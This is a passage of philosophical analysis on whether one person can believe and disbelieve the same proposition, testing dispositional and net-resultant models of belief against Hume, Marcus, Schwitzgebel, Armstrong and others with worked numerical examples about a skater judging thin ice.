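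In *Believing in Perceiving*, Quilty-Dunn holds that the losing side is itself a belief, not a mere inclination. His example is the Ames room, a distorted room in which a person in one corner looks nearly twice as tall as a person in another. On the theory he defends, seeing the two people automatically produces the belief that one is much taller, and learning about the trick does not remove it. A viewer who knows about the trick also has a contrary belief, which she endorses, meaning that she attributes it to herself and is willing to assert and defend it. She does not endorse the first belief. It would still be disposed to affect her speech and actions in the usual ways, but dispositions do not always take effect.

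He argues that a mind that compared each new perception with everything it already believed before accepting it would react too slowly to dangers such as tigers. He also points to partial effects, such as fear of a tiger that one knows is part of a virtual-reality display. He suggests an experiment to test whether the perceptual belief persists. If it does, people looking at an illusion should take longer to judge the illusory claim false than people who are not looking at one.

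Slower answers would not decide between Quilty-Dunn and Armstrong, though, because a suppressed inclination could slow people down just as an unendorsed belief could. Quilty-Dunn's other criterion is more promising. He thinks that a belief, unlike a mere appearance, can combine directly with other beliefs to yield conclusions. If people who know that the Ames room is a trick still draw conclusions from the false difference in height, that would be some evidence that they believe the difference is real. Apparently nobody had tested this with perception when he wrote. A dispositional theory depends less on such a test. The person who has measured the lines says that they are equal, bets on it and reasons from it, and only the way they look counts in favor of her believing that they are unequal.

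### The model in numbers

Combining subtraction with a minimum margin gives a simple model, but this is a reconstruction that neither Hume nor Goldstick states. Hume subtracts but sets no margin, and he is explaining how vivid an idea is, not analysing belief as a disposition. Goldstick says that the winning inclination is the belief but gives no formula. Problems with the model are therefore not objections to either of them.

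Let F be the total strength of a person's inclinations for *p*, and let A be the total strength of her inclinations against it. The remainder is

N = F − A

The model also needs a threshold *t*, which is how far one side has to be ahead before she counts as having made up her mind:

- if N is greater than *t*, she believes *p*
- if N is less than −*t*, she disbelieves *p*
- if N is anywhere from −*t* to *t*, she does neither, and if she has considered the question she is withholding

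Suppose that the warning sign and the dark colour of the ice give the skater inclinations of total strength 7 towards believing that it is thin. Her memory of crossing safely last week gives her an inclination of strength 4 the other way. N is 7 − 4 = 3, and if the threshold is 2, she believes that the ice is thin. If she then hears that last night was very cold, A might rise from 4 to 5. N would then fall to 2, which is not greater than the threshold, so she would stop believing that the ice is thin and withhold judgment.

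| The skater's state | F | A | N | Attitude when *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the warning | 7 | 4 | 3 | Believes |
| After news of the cold night | 7 | 5 | 2 | Withholds |
| Leaning towards last week's crossing | 4 | 7 | −3 | Disbelieves |
| One mild worry and nothing against it | 3 | 0 | 3 | Believes |
| Torn | 7 | 7 | 0 | Withholds |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Withholds, if she has considered the question |

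The model makes it easy to see why people find the exclusion claim compelling, since no number is both greater than 2 and less than −2. It also fits the ordinary facts that people can change their minds gradually and that a small piece of news can change the mind of someone near a threshold but not of someone more settled.

In Hume's own cases, an inclination with a strength of 7 is one backed by seven past voyages. Each voyage counts as one unit, and he insists that the units are all of the same kind and weight, so that only their number can affect the result. But the skater's inclinations come from a painted sign, a colour and a memory, and nothing makes these the same kind of thing.

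One could measure inclinations against each other. Two inclinations are equally strong if a person who has just those two, on opposite sides, comes out undecided. This gives the numbers some meaning, but it works only if inclinations add up in an orderly way, and they often don't. A second newspaper report adds very little if the skater knows that its writer copied the first. Similarly, Hume noticed that a person who deliberately repeats an idea to himself is no more inclined to believe it than if he had thought of it once, because the separate acts do not combine. F therefore has to account for how the inclinations depend on one another, so it can't be a simple total of everything on one side. The model provides no way to account for this dependence. In practice the figures are best read as rough comparisons, such as "somewhat stronger" or "about equal".

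### Torn and indifferent

The last two rows of the table are a bigger problem than the units, because they give N = 0 to two skaters in different states of mind. One has strong reasons on both sides. She reads the sign, looks at last week's tracks, hesitates and sleeps badly. The other has no inclination either way and barely cares.

Hume's example of opposing causes shows how evenly balanced inclinations resemble having no inclination at all, and how they differ. A peasant whose clock has stopped can say only that it often goes wrong, while a craftsman sees that the spring is pushing as hard as ever but a grain of dust is blocking the wheels. A clock with a run-down spring would also stand still, and its hands would look no different. But a puff of air will start only the jammed clock.

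The same sort of intervention distinguishes the two skaters. Suppose they both learn that a prankster put up the warning sign. The torn skater loses most of what was holding her back, and she may quickly conclude that the ice is safe. The indifferent skater never gave the sign any weight, so her view doesn't change. If the sign accounted for 6 of the 7 points holding the torn skater back, her totals go from 7 and 7 to 1 and 7, and N drops from 0 to −6. Predicting that drop requires F and A, not just the original remainder.

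The result is less clear when something new is added. If a stranger tells both skaters that the ice is thin, and this gives each of them an inclination of strength 3, each ends up with N = 3 and believes it. That may be right for some people, but somebody who has already weighed a sign, a set of tracks and a weather report will often be less impressed by one stranger's opinion than somebody with no other evidence would be. The model can reproduce this difference only if the stranger's remark gets a smaller number in the first case, which again means that the strengths depend on the inclinations a person already has.

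The net result hides smaller conflicts in the same way. In the table, a skater with totals of 7 and 4 gets the same result as one with totals of 3 and 0, although the first has a real doubt to overcome and the second has none. Hume describes a similar contrast between two routes to an imperfect belief. In one, irregular experience has produced only a weak habit, so the mind passes from one idea to the next without much force or any weighing. In the other, which he thought was much more common in reasoning about probabilities, the person deliberately compares the cases on each side and forms a single judgment from them. Two people could end up with equally hesitant beliefs even though only the one who compared cases had to overcome an opposing inclination.

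A defender of the model can reply that it is meant to represent only what people believe, not everything in their minds. Both skaters lack a belief about the ice, and N = 0 correctly represents that. The conflict is a further fact, which F and A represent. This is a good reply, but it is harder for a dispositionalist to make, because she thinks attitudes *are* patterns in what people are disposed to do, say and feel, and the two skaters' patterns are quite different. The torn skater would be relieved to hear that the ice was solid, but if it turned out to be thin, she would be equally ready to say she had known all along that something was wrong. If "withholding" covers both her and the indifferent skater, it covers people with very different dispositions.

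The stranger who has never heard of the lake also has N = 0, but she is not withholding judgment. The rule for withholding therefore needs its extra condition, which can't be derived from N.

### Is the remainder a probability?

The model gives a number, N, for how far someone leans towards a proposition. Whether N also measures her credence, or degree of confidence, depends on what her inclinations respond to.

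In a case like Hume's ships, if 100 ships have returned and 50 have not, two thirds have returned, the same proportion as when 2 have returned and 1 has not. An observer who sets his credence by the record would be about two-thirds confident in either case that the next ship will return. But subtracting the ships that have not returned from those that have leaves 50 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the threshold for belief is a remainder of 2, he believes in the first case that the next ship will return and withholds judgment in the second.

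| For | Against | Remainder | Share in favour | Remainder as a fraction of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 97 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The last two rows seem to be a bigger problem for subtraction. A port that lost 97 of its 197 ships gets the same remainder as one where all three ships came back. A cautious observer would not be certain after only three voyages, but he would surely be more hopeful about the second port. Hume's remark in the chapter on miracles also counts against subtraction. Subtracting fifty cases from a hundred leaves fifty, and fifty voyages without a loss would make anybody confident. Yet Hume calls the expectation doubtful when there are a hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other, as it should be if the proportion is what matters.

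His treatment of the die suggests a repair. There he does not start with six separate pushes and add them up. He starts with one push and divides it, so the total is always the same, and what remains is a *fraction* of it. In symbols, the remainder becomes

R = (F − A) / (F + A)

which is the last column of the table. R is just the share in favour, doubled, minus 1. It ranks cases exactly as the share does, and a threshold for R is a threshold for credence in disguise. For instance, requiring R to be greater than 0.5 is the same as requiring more than three quarters of the total to be in favour. R also fails to put the torn and the indifferent skater together. For the torn skater it is 0, while for the indifferent skater it is 0 divided by 0, which has no value.

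But the *Treatise* also contains the other version. Hume says that each new instance strengthens a habit, and he compares it to another stroke of the pencil that brightens the colours. On that view, a hundred ships against fifty should leave a stronger belief than two against one. In *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Mattey summarises the view as making the intensity of belief a function of "the superiority in numbers", which fits either version. Hume probably did not have the distinction clearly in mind.

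There are also cases in which plain subtraction gives exactly the right probability. Suppose that the skater has a cheap gauge that says "thin" or "not thin" and is right six times out of ten, whichever is the truth. She takes repeated readings at one spot, the errors are independent of one another, and she begins with no reason to favour either answer. Each "thin" reading then multiplies the odds that the ice is thin by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "not thin" reading divides them by 1.5. After F readings for and A against,

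odds that the ice is thin = 1.5^(F − A) = 1.5^N

Three readings of "thin" and none against give odds of about 3.4 to 1, a credence of 0.77. A hundred readings of "thin" and ninety-seven against give the same credence, because ninety-seven pairs of opposite readings cancel. Two readings of "thin" and one against give a credence of only 0.6, while a hundred and fifty readings split a hundred to fifty in favor of "thin" make it practically certain that the ice is thin.

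The record of ships is evidence about how *often* something happens, and each lost ship still counts in the proportion however many others return. The gauge readings are all about one fixed fact, the state of the ice at one spot, and a wrong reading is just a mistake. Subtraction can therefore be a correct way to work out a probability when the reports are independent, equally reliable and about a single fact, but it fails for frequencies. Most of what inclines people to believe things is less independent and less evenly reliable than that.

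Even where N does fix her credence, a credence still differs from an inclination. The person looking at the Müller-Lyer lines may feel a strong visual pull towards thinking that they are unequal, yet have a credence close to 0 that they are.

### Is more for than against enough?

With the threshold at 0, the slightest surplus in favour makes someone a believer. Hume takes the extreme case of ten thousand experiences on one side and ten thousand and one on the other, and says that people prefer the larger number. He admits that nobody could *feel* so small a difference in vividness. People prefer the larger number because they have noticed with small sums, such as three guineas and two, that more of something has a greater effect, and they extend this to large sums as a general rule.

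Someone who has to bet can sensibly prefer the side with one more case without believing that side is right. If the skater had ten thousand and one reasons to think the ice was thin and ten thousand equally good reasons to think it was not, "I don't know" would be a much more accurate answer than "it's thin". A threshold of 0 also makes withholding judgment almost impossible, since that would require an exact tie, so she would pass from belief to disbelief with hardly any indecision in between.

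Theories of credence face the same choice. In the early 1990s the philosopher Richard Foley discussed what he called the Lockean thesis, after John Locke, that to believe a proposition is to be sufficiently confident of it. If any credence above 0.5 is sufficient, the credence of two thirds for the die with four sides of one kind counts as belief, but most people would say only that they think the first figure is more likely. A higher threshold, such as 0.9, avoids this, although nothing makes 0.9 better than 0.89. Defenders of the thesis generally accept that the boundary is vague, and a defender of the net-resultant model can say the same about *t*.

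Using credences would not distinguish someone who is torn from someone who is indifferent. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about five hundred heads has a credence of roughly 0.5 that the next toss will be heads, and so may someone who has never seen the coin before. Three heads in a row should hardly affect the first person but might make the second suspect that the coin is biased. The problem is using a single number, whether it comes from subtraction or some other method.

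Raising the threshold does not remove every difficulty either. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, the credence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, someone who knows the odds believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one of them will win. Foley accepted this and concluded that a rational person can have beliefs that cannot all be true. She still does not believe and disbelieve the same proposition, because she does not reject, for any ticket, the claim that it will lose. But many people find it wrong to say that she believes her own ticket will lose, because they think she would not have bought it if she really believed that.

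The subtraction model gives the same result. A great deal inclines her to think that the ticket will lose and very little inclines her to think that it won't, so N is far above any reasonable threshold. If she nevertheless doesn't believe that it will lose, then a large surplus is not sufficient for belief, and something other than the balance of inclinations must make the difference. A defender can answer that she does believe it, and that she bought the ticket because the prize was large and she could hope to win it for little money.

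The right threshold also depends on what one means by "believe". A small surplus is enough for the quite weak opinions that people often express with "I think", as in "I think the shop shuts at six, but it's worth checking." For committed acceptance, which is what Smart means by "belief", the surplus would have to be large enough that the skater treated the question as closed. With totals of 7 and 4, she might tell her friend that she thinks the ice is thin, then look for someone with a drill to check.

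## Does the dispositional account rule out believing and disbelieving at once?

The subtraction model rules out believing and disbelieving the same proposition, so the exclusion claim would be true if belief had to work that way. Philosophers have given at least four arguments for the claim, not all of which depend on a dispositional theory. Some are about believing *p* and believing not-*p* rather than believing and disbelieving *p*. The difference matters less here because nearly the same dispositions go with disbelieving *p* and believing not-*p*.

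### Contradictory claims and contrary properties

In Book IV of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that nobody can believe the same thing to be and not to be. Some people thought that Heraclitus had believed just that, and Aristotle answers that people do not necessarily believe what they say. He then argues from contrary properties, which are properties like hot and cold that cannot both belong to one thing at one time. Maciej Tarnowski reconstructs the argument in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, and a slightly shorter version goes like this:

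1. Nothing can both have and lack the same property at the same time.
2. Beliefs are properties of the mind, and beliefs in contradictory propositions are contrary properties.
3. Anything that has a property lacks every property contrary to it.
4. So nobody can have beliefs in two contradictory propositions at the same time.

Łukasiewicz objected to the claim that the two beliefs are contrary properties, because only things that can be true or false can contradict each other. The proposition that the ice is thin can be true or false, but the skater's property of believing it cannot, any more than her height can. Two signs with contradictory messages can both exist, and likewise the contradiction between the two propositions doesn't show that the properties of believing them conflict.

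Aristotle tries to connect the two in *On Interpretation*, where he says that a man who judges a good thing to be bad must at the same time understand that it is not good. Łukasiewicz replied that this confuses logic with psychology. "It is not good" may follow from "it is bad", but people do not always believe what follows from their beliefs.

This leaves a gap in Aristotle's argument but does not show that his conclusion is false. Two states of mind might exclude each other for a reason unrelated to the logic of their contents. Filling the gap requires explaining what about believing and disbelieving stops one person from doing both to the same proposition at once.

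### Attitudes for and against

The philosopher Raphael Demos suggested an explanation in 1960, in a paper on self-deception. Bruce, in *An Investigation of Self-Deception* (1975), quotes the key sentence, which begins "Believing and disbelieving are pro and con attitudes; they are contraries". Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Believing *p* is an attitude for *p*, and disbelieving *p* is an attitude against *p*.
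2. Attitudes for and against the same thing are contraries.
3. Nobody can have contrary attitudes at the same time and in the same respect.
4. So nobody can believe and disbelieve *p* at the same time and in the same respect.

Łukasiewicz's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because the conflict is between the two attitudes, not between two propositions. The argument also works whether or not disbelieving *p* is the same as believing not-*p*.

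However, "for" and "against" are ambiguous. Someone offered a job abroad may be for taking it because of the pay and against taking it because she would miss her friends. She can have both attitudes if they are just inclinations, but not if being for the job means favouring it on balance. Similarly, if believing *p* were only being inclined to accept it, belief and disbelief would not be contraries. They are contraries if believing *p* is favouring it on balance, but then the argument assumes the on-balance view and can't support it. A philosopher who thinks the skater has two opposed beliefs, neither of which has defeated the other, has no reason to accept that assumption.

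The words "in the same respect" weaken the conclusion further. A flag can be red and white if one part is red and another is white. If talking about the ice and walking on it count as different respects, the skater can be for the claim in one respect and against it in the other. Demos may not have accepted the unqualified conclusion. Bruce points out that Demos says only that having both attitudes "would seem" to be impossible, and then defends an account of self-deception on which people have both.

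### Acting as if the impossible were true

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued from an explicitly dispositional theory, on which a person believes that S if, in certain circumstances, they are disposed to act as if the state of affairs S obtained. Those circumstances include the person's own needs and desires. A state of affairs is an arrangement of things, properties and relations, such as the ice being thin.

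Braithwaite had also defined belief in terms of acting as if something were true, but he required the believer to entertain a proposition. In a note to *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing*, first published in 1990, Marcus objects that this rules out unconscious beliefs and the beliefs of creatures without language. Wilkinson (2013), in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, quotes her example of a man and his dog, stranded in a desert, who both hurry towards a mirage. If the man believes that there is something to drink there, it is hard to see why the dog does not.

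Her definition suggests the following argument:

1. To believe something is to be disposed to act as if it obtained.
2. Nothing counts as acting as if an impossible state of affairs obtained.
3. It is impossible for the ice to be both thin and not thin.
4. So nobody can believe that the ice is both thin and not thin.

Tarnowski presents this as an argument that nobody can have two contradictory beliefs, but Marcus did not go that far. According to Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, she thought that someone could believe that London is pretty and also believe that it is not. She denied only that anyone could have the single belief that it is both. Her conclusion would rule out having the two beliefs only if anyone who had them also had the single one, and there is little reason to think so. It is possible to act as if the ice were thin, and also possible to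 act as if it were not. The argument gives no reason why one person couldn't be disposed to do each on different occasions.

Even the narrower conclusion is doubtful, because some impossible things are easy to act on. Wittgenstein wondered whether anyone could believe that 13 × 13 = 196 (the correct answer is 169), and answered that he could at least say he believed it and act accordingly. A builder who made this mistake might order 196 tiles for a floor of 13 rows of 13 and be surprised to have 27 left over. He would be acting as if something impossible were true, and his behaviour would be easy to understand.

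Richard makes the same point with a dog, adapting Aesop's fable. The dog is crossing a stream on a plank with a piece of meat in its mouth when it sees the meat reflected in the water. Normally, when it wants two things, it drops the first, fetches the second, puts one on top of the other and picks up both. So it drops the meat on the plank and goes after what it sees below, planning to carry both pieces home. Since there is only one piece, the dog is trying to put it on top of itself, which is impossible. According to Richard, behaviour depends on how a creature is in touch with a thing as well as on which thing it is. Here the dog is in touch with the same meat in two ways, by taste and by sight.

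In her 1990 paper, Marcus conceded part of this. She allowed that someone who gives one thing two names, and says contradictory things under the two names, is disposed to act as if something impossible were true. She then proposed that philosophers should revise the concept of belief so that this disposition wouldn't count as believing the impossible thing.

Her claim is more plausible when the belief is a flat contradiction about what the person knows is the same ice, because it is hard to see how anyone would act on such a belief. But hardly anyone would attribute that belief to the skater anyway.

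Marcus also compared belief with knowledge. If someone claims to know something and then finds out that it is false, she has to take back the claim to have known it. Marcus thought that someone who finds out that what she claimed to believe is *impossible* should similarly take back the claim to have believed it. Olsson (2015), in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, doubts that many people share this intuition, since it seems more natural to say that one used to have a false belief. He finds the comparison itself attractive, though, and thinks that it supports a stronger thesis at least as well:

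- **Marcus's thesis.** If a person believes something, then it is possible.
- **Olsson's thesis.** There is a possible world, a complete way things could have been, in which everything the person believes is true.

Marcus's thesis allows the skater to believe that the ice is thin and also to believe that it is not, because each proposition is possible on its own. Olsson's thesis rules this out because the two propositions are not both true in any possible world. He notes that Curtis Brown had already argued in 1991 that Marcus's reasoning, if it worked, would rule out contradictory beliefs whether or not she intended it to.

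The comparison with knowledge does not really support the stronger thesis. All the things a person knows are true in the same world because each of them is true in the actual one, but things that are possible individually may not be possible together. Olsson's thesis also excludes far more than contradictory pairs. In the lottery example, it implies that at least one of the person's beliefs about the tickets is not really a belief, but there may be no good way to pick out which.

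Olsson has another reason for wanting it. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person who had contradictory beliefs and believed everything that followed from them would believe every proposition. She would then have no basis for working out which belief to give up, a condition some philosophers call "epistemic hell". But neither the skater nor anyone else believes everything that follows from their beliefs. In *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing*, Marcus remarks that a computer with proper rules of deduction and one contradiction would affirm any sentence, and that this raises no problem of coherence, in her sense, until someone acts on the output. Olsson states his conclusion for a fully rational person, who perhaps would have only beliefs that could all be true together, but the exclusion claim is about everybody.

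### Two personalities at once

Schwitzgebel's argument in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* depends on the whole pattern of a person's dispositions. Nobody can have the dispositions of an extravert and those of an introvert at the same time, and he thinks that contradictory beliefs are "structurally impossible" for the same reason. Applied to disbelief, the argument is:

1. To believe *p* is to have the pattern of dispositions characteristic of believing *p*, and to disbelieve *p* is to have the pattern characteristic of disbelieving it.
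2. The two patterns include opposite dispositions for the same circumstances.
3. Nobody can have opposite dispositions for the same circumstances.
4. So nobody can believe and disbelieve *p* at the same time.

The lists for believing and disbelieving that the ice is thin do conflict in this way, since a believer would say that it is thin if asked, and a disbeliever would deny it. But opposing tendencies can coexist, so Schwitzgebel's argument works only if being "disposed" to do something means that one would actually do it.

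Given that sense, nobody can match both patterns *completely*. But Schwitzgebel does not require a complete match, so the question is whether one person could match both well enough.

Suppose that the patterns for belief and disbelief have the same seven entries, as in the table of the skater's dispositions. Suppose also that the entries count equally and that nobody can fit both sides of one entry. If a person needs five entries to believe *p* and five to disbelieve it, she can't do both, because she would need ten. If three were enough for each, she could do both. In general, exclusion follows if each attitude requires more than half of the total, but not if half or less is enough for each.

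Unequal weights don't change this as long as each entry has the same weight in both patterns. But if, for example, speech made up 60 per cent of the pattern for belief and walking made up 60 per cent of the pattern for disbelief, the skater would have more than half of each. Such different weights seem hard to justify, especially for someone who thinks that disbelieving *p* is just believing not-*p*.

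More realistically, the weights could differ because, for Schwitzgebel, the match that counts depends on why someone is asking. A person choosing a speaker for a talk on winter safety might reasonably say that the skater believes the ice is thin. A person deciding whether to wait on the bank with a rope might say that she obviously doesn't think so. Each description may be fine in its own conversation, but it doesn't follow that anyone could truly say in a *single* conversation that she both believes and disbelieves that the ice is thin.

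Personality is a fairly good comparison. If a man is lively at work and withdrawn at home, people tend to say he is an extravert at work, or a bit of both. Few would insist that he is an extravert and also an introvert. Schwitzgebel thinks we likewise don't need to say that a person has two contradictory beliefs. Anyone who does say this has to explain in which respects the person acts and reacts like a believer of each. In Schwitzgebel's view, that explanation already describes the person's dispositions, so the two beliefs add nothing to it. This is a reason to describe the skater differently, but it doesn't show that she *cannot* have both attitudes.

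### A proof, and what it assumes

For the net-resultant model, on the other hand, there is a proof. In that model, a person believes *p* if N, the balance of her inclinations, is greater than the threshold *t*, and disbelieves *p* if N is less than −*t*. Suppose that she does both. Then

*t* < N < −*t*

and so *t* is less than −*t*, which is true only if *t* is negative. But *t* is how far one side has to be ahead, so it is zero or more. It follows that nobody can believe and disbelieve *p*.

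A negative threshold would defeat the purpose of the on-balance view, because someone could believe and disbelieve a proposition without having a surplus on either side. If *t* were −1, a skater with an N of 0 would believe that the ice was thin, because 0 is greater than −1, and would also disbelieve it, because 0 is less than 1.

Tarnowski argues that only psychological research could support the claim that nobody has contradictory beliefs, and that even if everyone studied were consistent, this wouldn't show that inconsistency was impossible. He overlooks arguments like the one above, which needs no research because the model defines belief and disbelief in a way that rules out having both at once toward the same proposition. But research would still have to show that the model fits real people.

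The proof works only if a person has a single net inclination, N. It assumes that her inclinations for and against a proposition lie on one scale, and that N is their total at one time and in one set of circumstances. It also assumes that her belief is this total rather than any one of the inclinations.

Dropping the assumption about time makes the least difference. If N is 3 on Monday and −3 on Tuesday, the skater has changed her mind, which the exclusion claim allows. The case is less clear if N swings between 3 and −3 every few seconds as she looks from the warning sign to last week's tracks. Standing beliefs are supposed to last longer than that, so it seems better to say she is wavering. Averaging N over an hour would again give a single number, so the proof would still apply.

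### By the fire and on the lake

Changes in circumstances are more of a problem. Suppose that by the fire, where the warnings are vivid to her, the skater's totals are 7 for the ice's being thin and 4 against. On the lake with her skates on, they are 4 and 7, so N is 3 by the fire and −3 on the lake. Suppose also that she learns nothing new on the way, and that walking there only changes how strongly what she already knows affects her.

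The skater is always disposed to accept that the ice is thin when she is by the fire and to reject it when she is on the lake. She keeps each disposition when she is somewhere else, just as salt is soluble while it is still in the cellar. A dispositional theory of belief is also supposed to cover people who are in neither place, such as a skater who is asleep. So it can't just say that she believes the ice is thin while she is by the fire and disbelieves it once she is on the lake.

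Whether she has both *attitudes* depends on which circumstances count. With a threshold of 2, there are several possible rules:

| Rule for having an attitude | What it implies about the skater | Could anyone have both attitudes? |
|---|---|---|
| N passes the threshold in her present circumstances | She believes by the fire and disbelieves on the lake | No |
| N passes it in *some* ordinary circumstances | She believes and disbelieves, wherever she is | Yes |
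| N passes it in *all* ordinary circumstances | She neither believes nor disbelieves | No |
| The *average* of N passes it | It depends on how much each place counts | No |

If only her present circumstances count, her beliefs change every time she goes in or out, although she learns nothing. Counting any ordinary circumstances lets her have both attitudes, but it also makes belief very easy to have, since the right mood or company can make most people lean most ways. If N has to pass the threshold in all ordinary circumstances, hardly anybody believes anything that they sometimes doubt. If the average counts, her belief can, oddly, depend partly on how much time she spends by the fire. When both places count equally, the average is 0 and she withholds judgment. If she spends nine tenths of the winter indoors and the places count in proportion, it is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 2.4, and she believes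 that the ice is thin.

None of these rules is clearly right, and the idea of a disposition doesn't favour any of them. Marcus's definition mentions "certain" circumstances without saying which. If the circumstances that count for believing *p* can differ from those that count for believing not-*p*, a person can have both beliefs on her definition, as she thought people could.

### Two totals instead of one

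The model can also keep the two totals separate instead of subtracting one from the other. On this version, the skater believes *p* if F, her total for *p*, is greater than 5, and disbelieves *p* if A, her total against it, is greater than 5.

| The skater's state | F | A | On-balance rule, *t* = 2 | Separate thresholds of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the warning | 7 | 4 | Believes | Believes |
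| One mild worry and nothing against it | 3 | 0 | Believes | Neither |
| Torn | 7 | 7 | Withholds | Believes and disbelieves |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Withholds | Neither |

Unlike the on-balance rule, this version distinguishes the torn skater from the indifferent one, and it allows someone to believe and disbelieve the same proposition. However, it implies that someone who weighs strong reasons on both sides, says "I don't know" and goes to find a drill both believes and disbelieves the proposition. That is the wrong result, because she is clearly withholding judgment.

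The effect that reasons on one side normally have on the other seems to be missing. Bruce compares a person who appreciates that two claims are incompatible to someone with a wheel in her mind. Whatever makes one claim more credible to her turns the wheel and makes the other less credible. In the model, this could mean that F and A always add up to the same amount, say 10. They then can't both be greater than 5, so the model again rules out believing and disbelieving at once. It would not do so if the thresholds were 4, since F and A could both be 5.

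Bruce thinks that for some pairs of claims, nobody can believe either one without appreciating that the two are incompatible, and nobody who appreciates this can believe both. His examples include "Jones is sitting" and "Jones is not sitting", and "the ice is thin" and "the ice is not thin" would surely be another. If someone sincerely asserted both claims in such a pair, people would say that he had changed his mind, had misspoken or did not understand his own words.

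This fairly describes how people usually react, and how evidence usually affects someone thinking about both claims together, but it is less clear that it has to be so. Tarnowski discusses a similar view, on which people who learn that something is false have to stop believing it. He objects that this principle already assumes that nobody can believe *p* while believing that *p* is false, so it can't be used to prove that. Bruce's claim that appreciating the conflict prevents a person from having both beliefs also needs support that doesn't assume this. Tarnowski also mentions a patient who insisted that he was dead. When his doctor asked whether a dead man could speak, the patient saw that his words defied logic but could not change his thinking.

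### The sum or the parts

All of these versions add up a person's inclinations into one total or two, but perhaps nothing in her mind adds them up.

Armstrong, in *Further Considerations about Belief* (1973), holds that people can believe contradictory propositions at the same time. He contrasts this with both believing and not believing *p*, which he considers impossible except perhaps in borderline cases, where saying both might have a point, as saying "it is raining and it is not raining" does in a Scotch mist. His least controversial case is a person who believes *p* and also believes something logically equivalent to not-*p*, without having noticed the equivalence. He thinks the contradiction can also be quite obvious. The mind, he writes, is "a large place and an untidy place", and a person may fail to bring two beliefs together, perhaps for emotional reasons.

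This is compatible with Armstrong's view of illusions, in which a stronger belief holds a weaker one in check, if a belief can do so only when the mind brings the two together. A person looking at the Müller-Lyer lines is thinking about what she sees and what she has measured at the same time. But someone who keeps her financial worries out of her mind while she shops may never compare them with her confidence that she can afford a new coat.

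Suppose the skater has one group of inclinations that guides what she says, with totals of 7 for the ice's being thin and 0 against, and another that guides how she moves, with totals of 0 for and 7 against. Adding everything together gives an N of 0, so on the net-resultant model she is withholding judgment. But she doesn't say "I don't know" or test the ice with a stick, as an undecided person might. She says without hesitation that the ice is thin, and she walks on it without hesitation too. Calculating N separately for each group gives 7 and −7, which at least fits what she says and does.

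This doesn't prove that she has two opposed attitudes. One could say instead that neither group amounts to a belief, because a belief should guide both speech and movement. But it shows that the proof excludes double attitudes only in people whose inclinations combine. Armstrong's explanation is also limited, because it works best for people who never consider the two claims together, and the skater repeats that the ice is thin while she is walking on it.

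### Which dispositional theories entail exclusion?

Tarnowski concludes that no form of dispositionalism entails that people cannot have contradictory beliefs. In his view, behaviour shows that someone has a belief only if it positively indicates that belief. Failing to act as if the ice on a lake were thin isn't enough for believing that it is not thin. Otherwise, a stranger who has never heard of the lake would believe that too. So believing *p* and believing not-*p* each require their own pattern of behaviour. Tarnowski thinks it would be dogmatic to refuse to attribute both beliefs to someone who shows both patterns, if there is no evidence that she rejects either belief.

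He is right about failing to act, and this defeats a quick argument that whoever acts on not-*p* is not acting on *p*. But two positive states can still exclude each other, as being wholly north of a river excludes being wholly south of it. So each theory has to be considered separately, according to how much it requires of a believer.

| Theory | What believing *p* requires | Does exclusion follow? |
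|---|---|---|
| Net resultant | A surplus of inclinations for *p* | Yes, if the person has only one N |
| Separate thresholds | Strong inclinations for *p*, whatever there is against it | No, unless strength on one side reduces strength on the other |
| Acting as if *p* (Braithwaite, Marcus) | Being disposed to act as if *p* obtained | Only if the same circumstances count for both attitudes and "disposed" means "would" |
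| Ryle's list | Being prone to do many different things | No, because Ryle gives no rule for people who do only some of them |
| Cohen's feelings | Being disposed normally to feel that *p* is true and not-*p* false, when considering the question | Yes, if "normally" means more than half the time and nobody feels both ways at once |
| Matching a stereotype (Schwitzgebel) | Fitting the pattern for *p* well enough | Yes for a complete fit, but for a partial fit only if it must cover more than half and the entries count equally for both attitudes |

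On Cohen's theory, whether someone can believe and disbelieve the same proposition depends on whether she can feel that it is true and feel that it is false at the same time. Suppose that the skater feels that the ice is thin on six of every ten occasions when she considers the question, and feels that it is not thin on six of every ten. She must then feel both on at least two of those ten occasions. If people can feel both at once, as one might expect of someone in real turmoil, then Cohen's theory allows her to have both attitudes.

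A dispositional theory therefore rules out believing and disbelieving the same proposition at once when it adds that a believer needs a surplus, or more than half, of whatever the theory measures, and measures both attitudes in the same way. The idea that belief is a disposition doesn't rule this out by itself. The added requirement is sensible, because a theory with a weaker one will often count undecided people as believing both sides. But a dispositionalist who thinks that the skater both believes and disbelieves that the ice is thin can reject the requirement without giving up dispositionalism.

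## Can the two attitudes exist at different levels of consciousness?

Demos called belief and disbelief contraries, but he also thought that people who deceive themselves have both. He explained this in "Lying to Oneself" (1960) by saying that a person can be aware of the two attitudes in different ways. If he was right, belief and disbelief exclude each other only when they are at the same level of awareness.

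### Why lying to oneself seems to take two beliefs

Demos began with one person deceiving another. A liar may fail to convince anybody, and people can deceive others without telling a lie, so he combined the two ideas in one definition, which Bruce quotes. B deceives C when

- B intends to give C a mistaken belief,
- B succeeds, and
- B knows, and believes, that what he tells C is false.

Demos then let B and C be the same person. One of his examples is a mother who has convinced herself that her prodigal son is a fine boy (*p*). She knows and believes that *p* is false as the deceiver, but believes *p* as the person deceived. So she believes *p* and not-*p* at the same time, which Demos also described as believing and disbelieving *p*.

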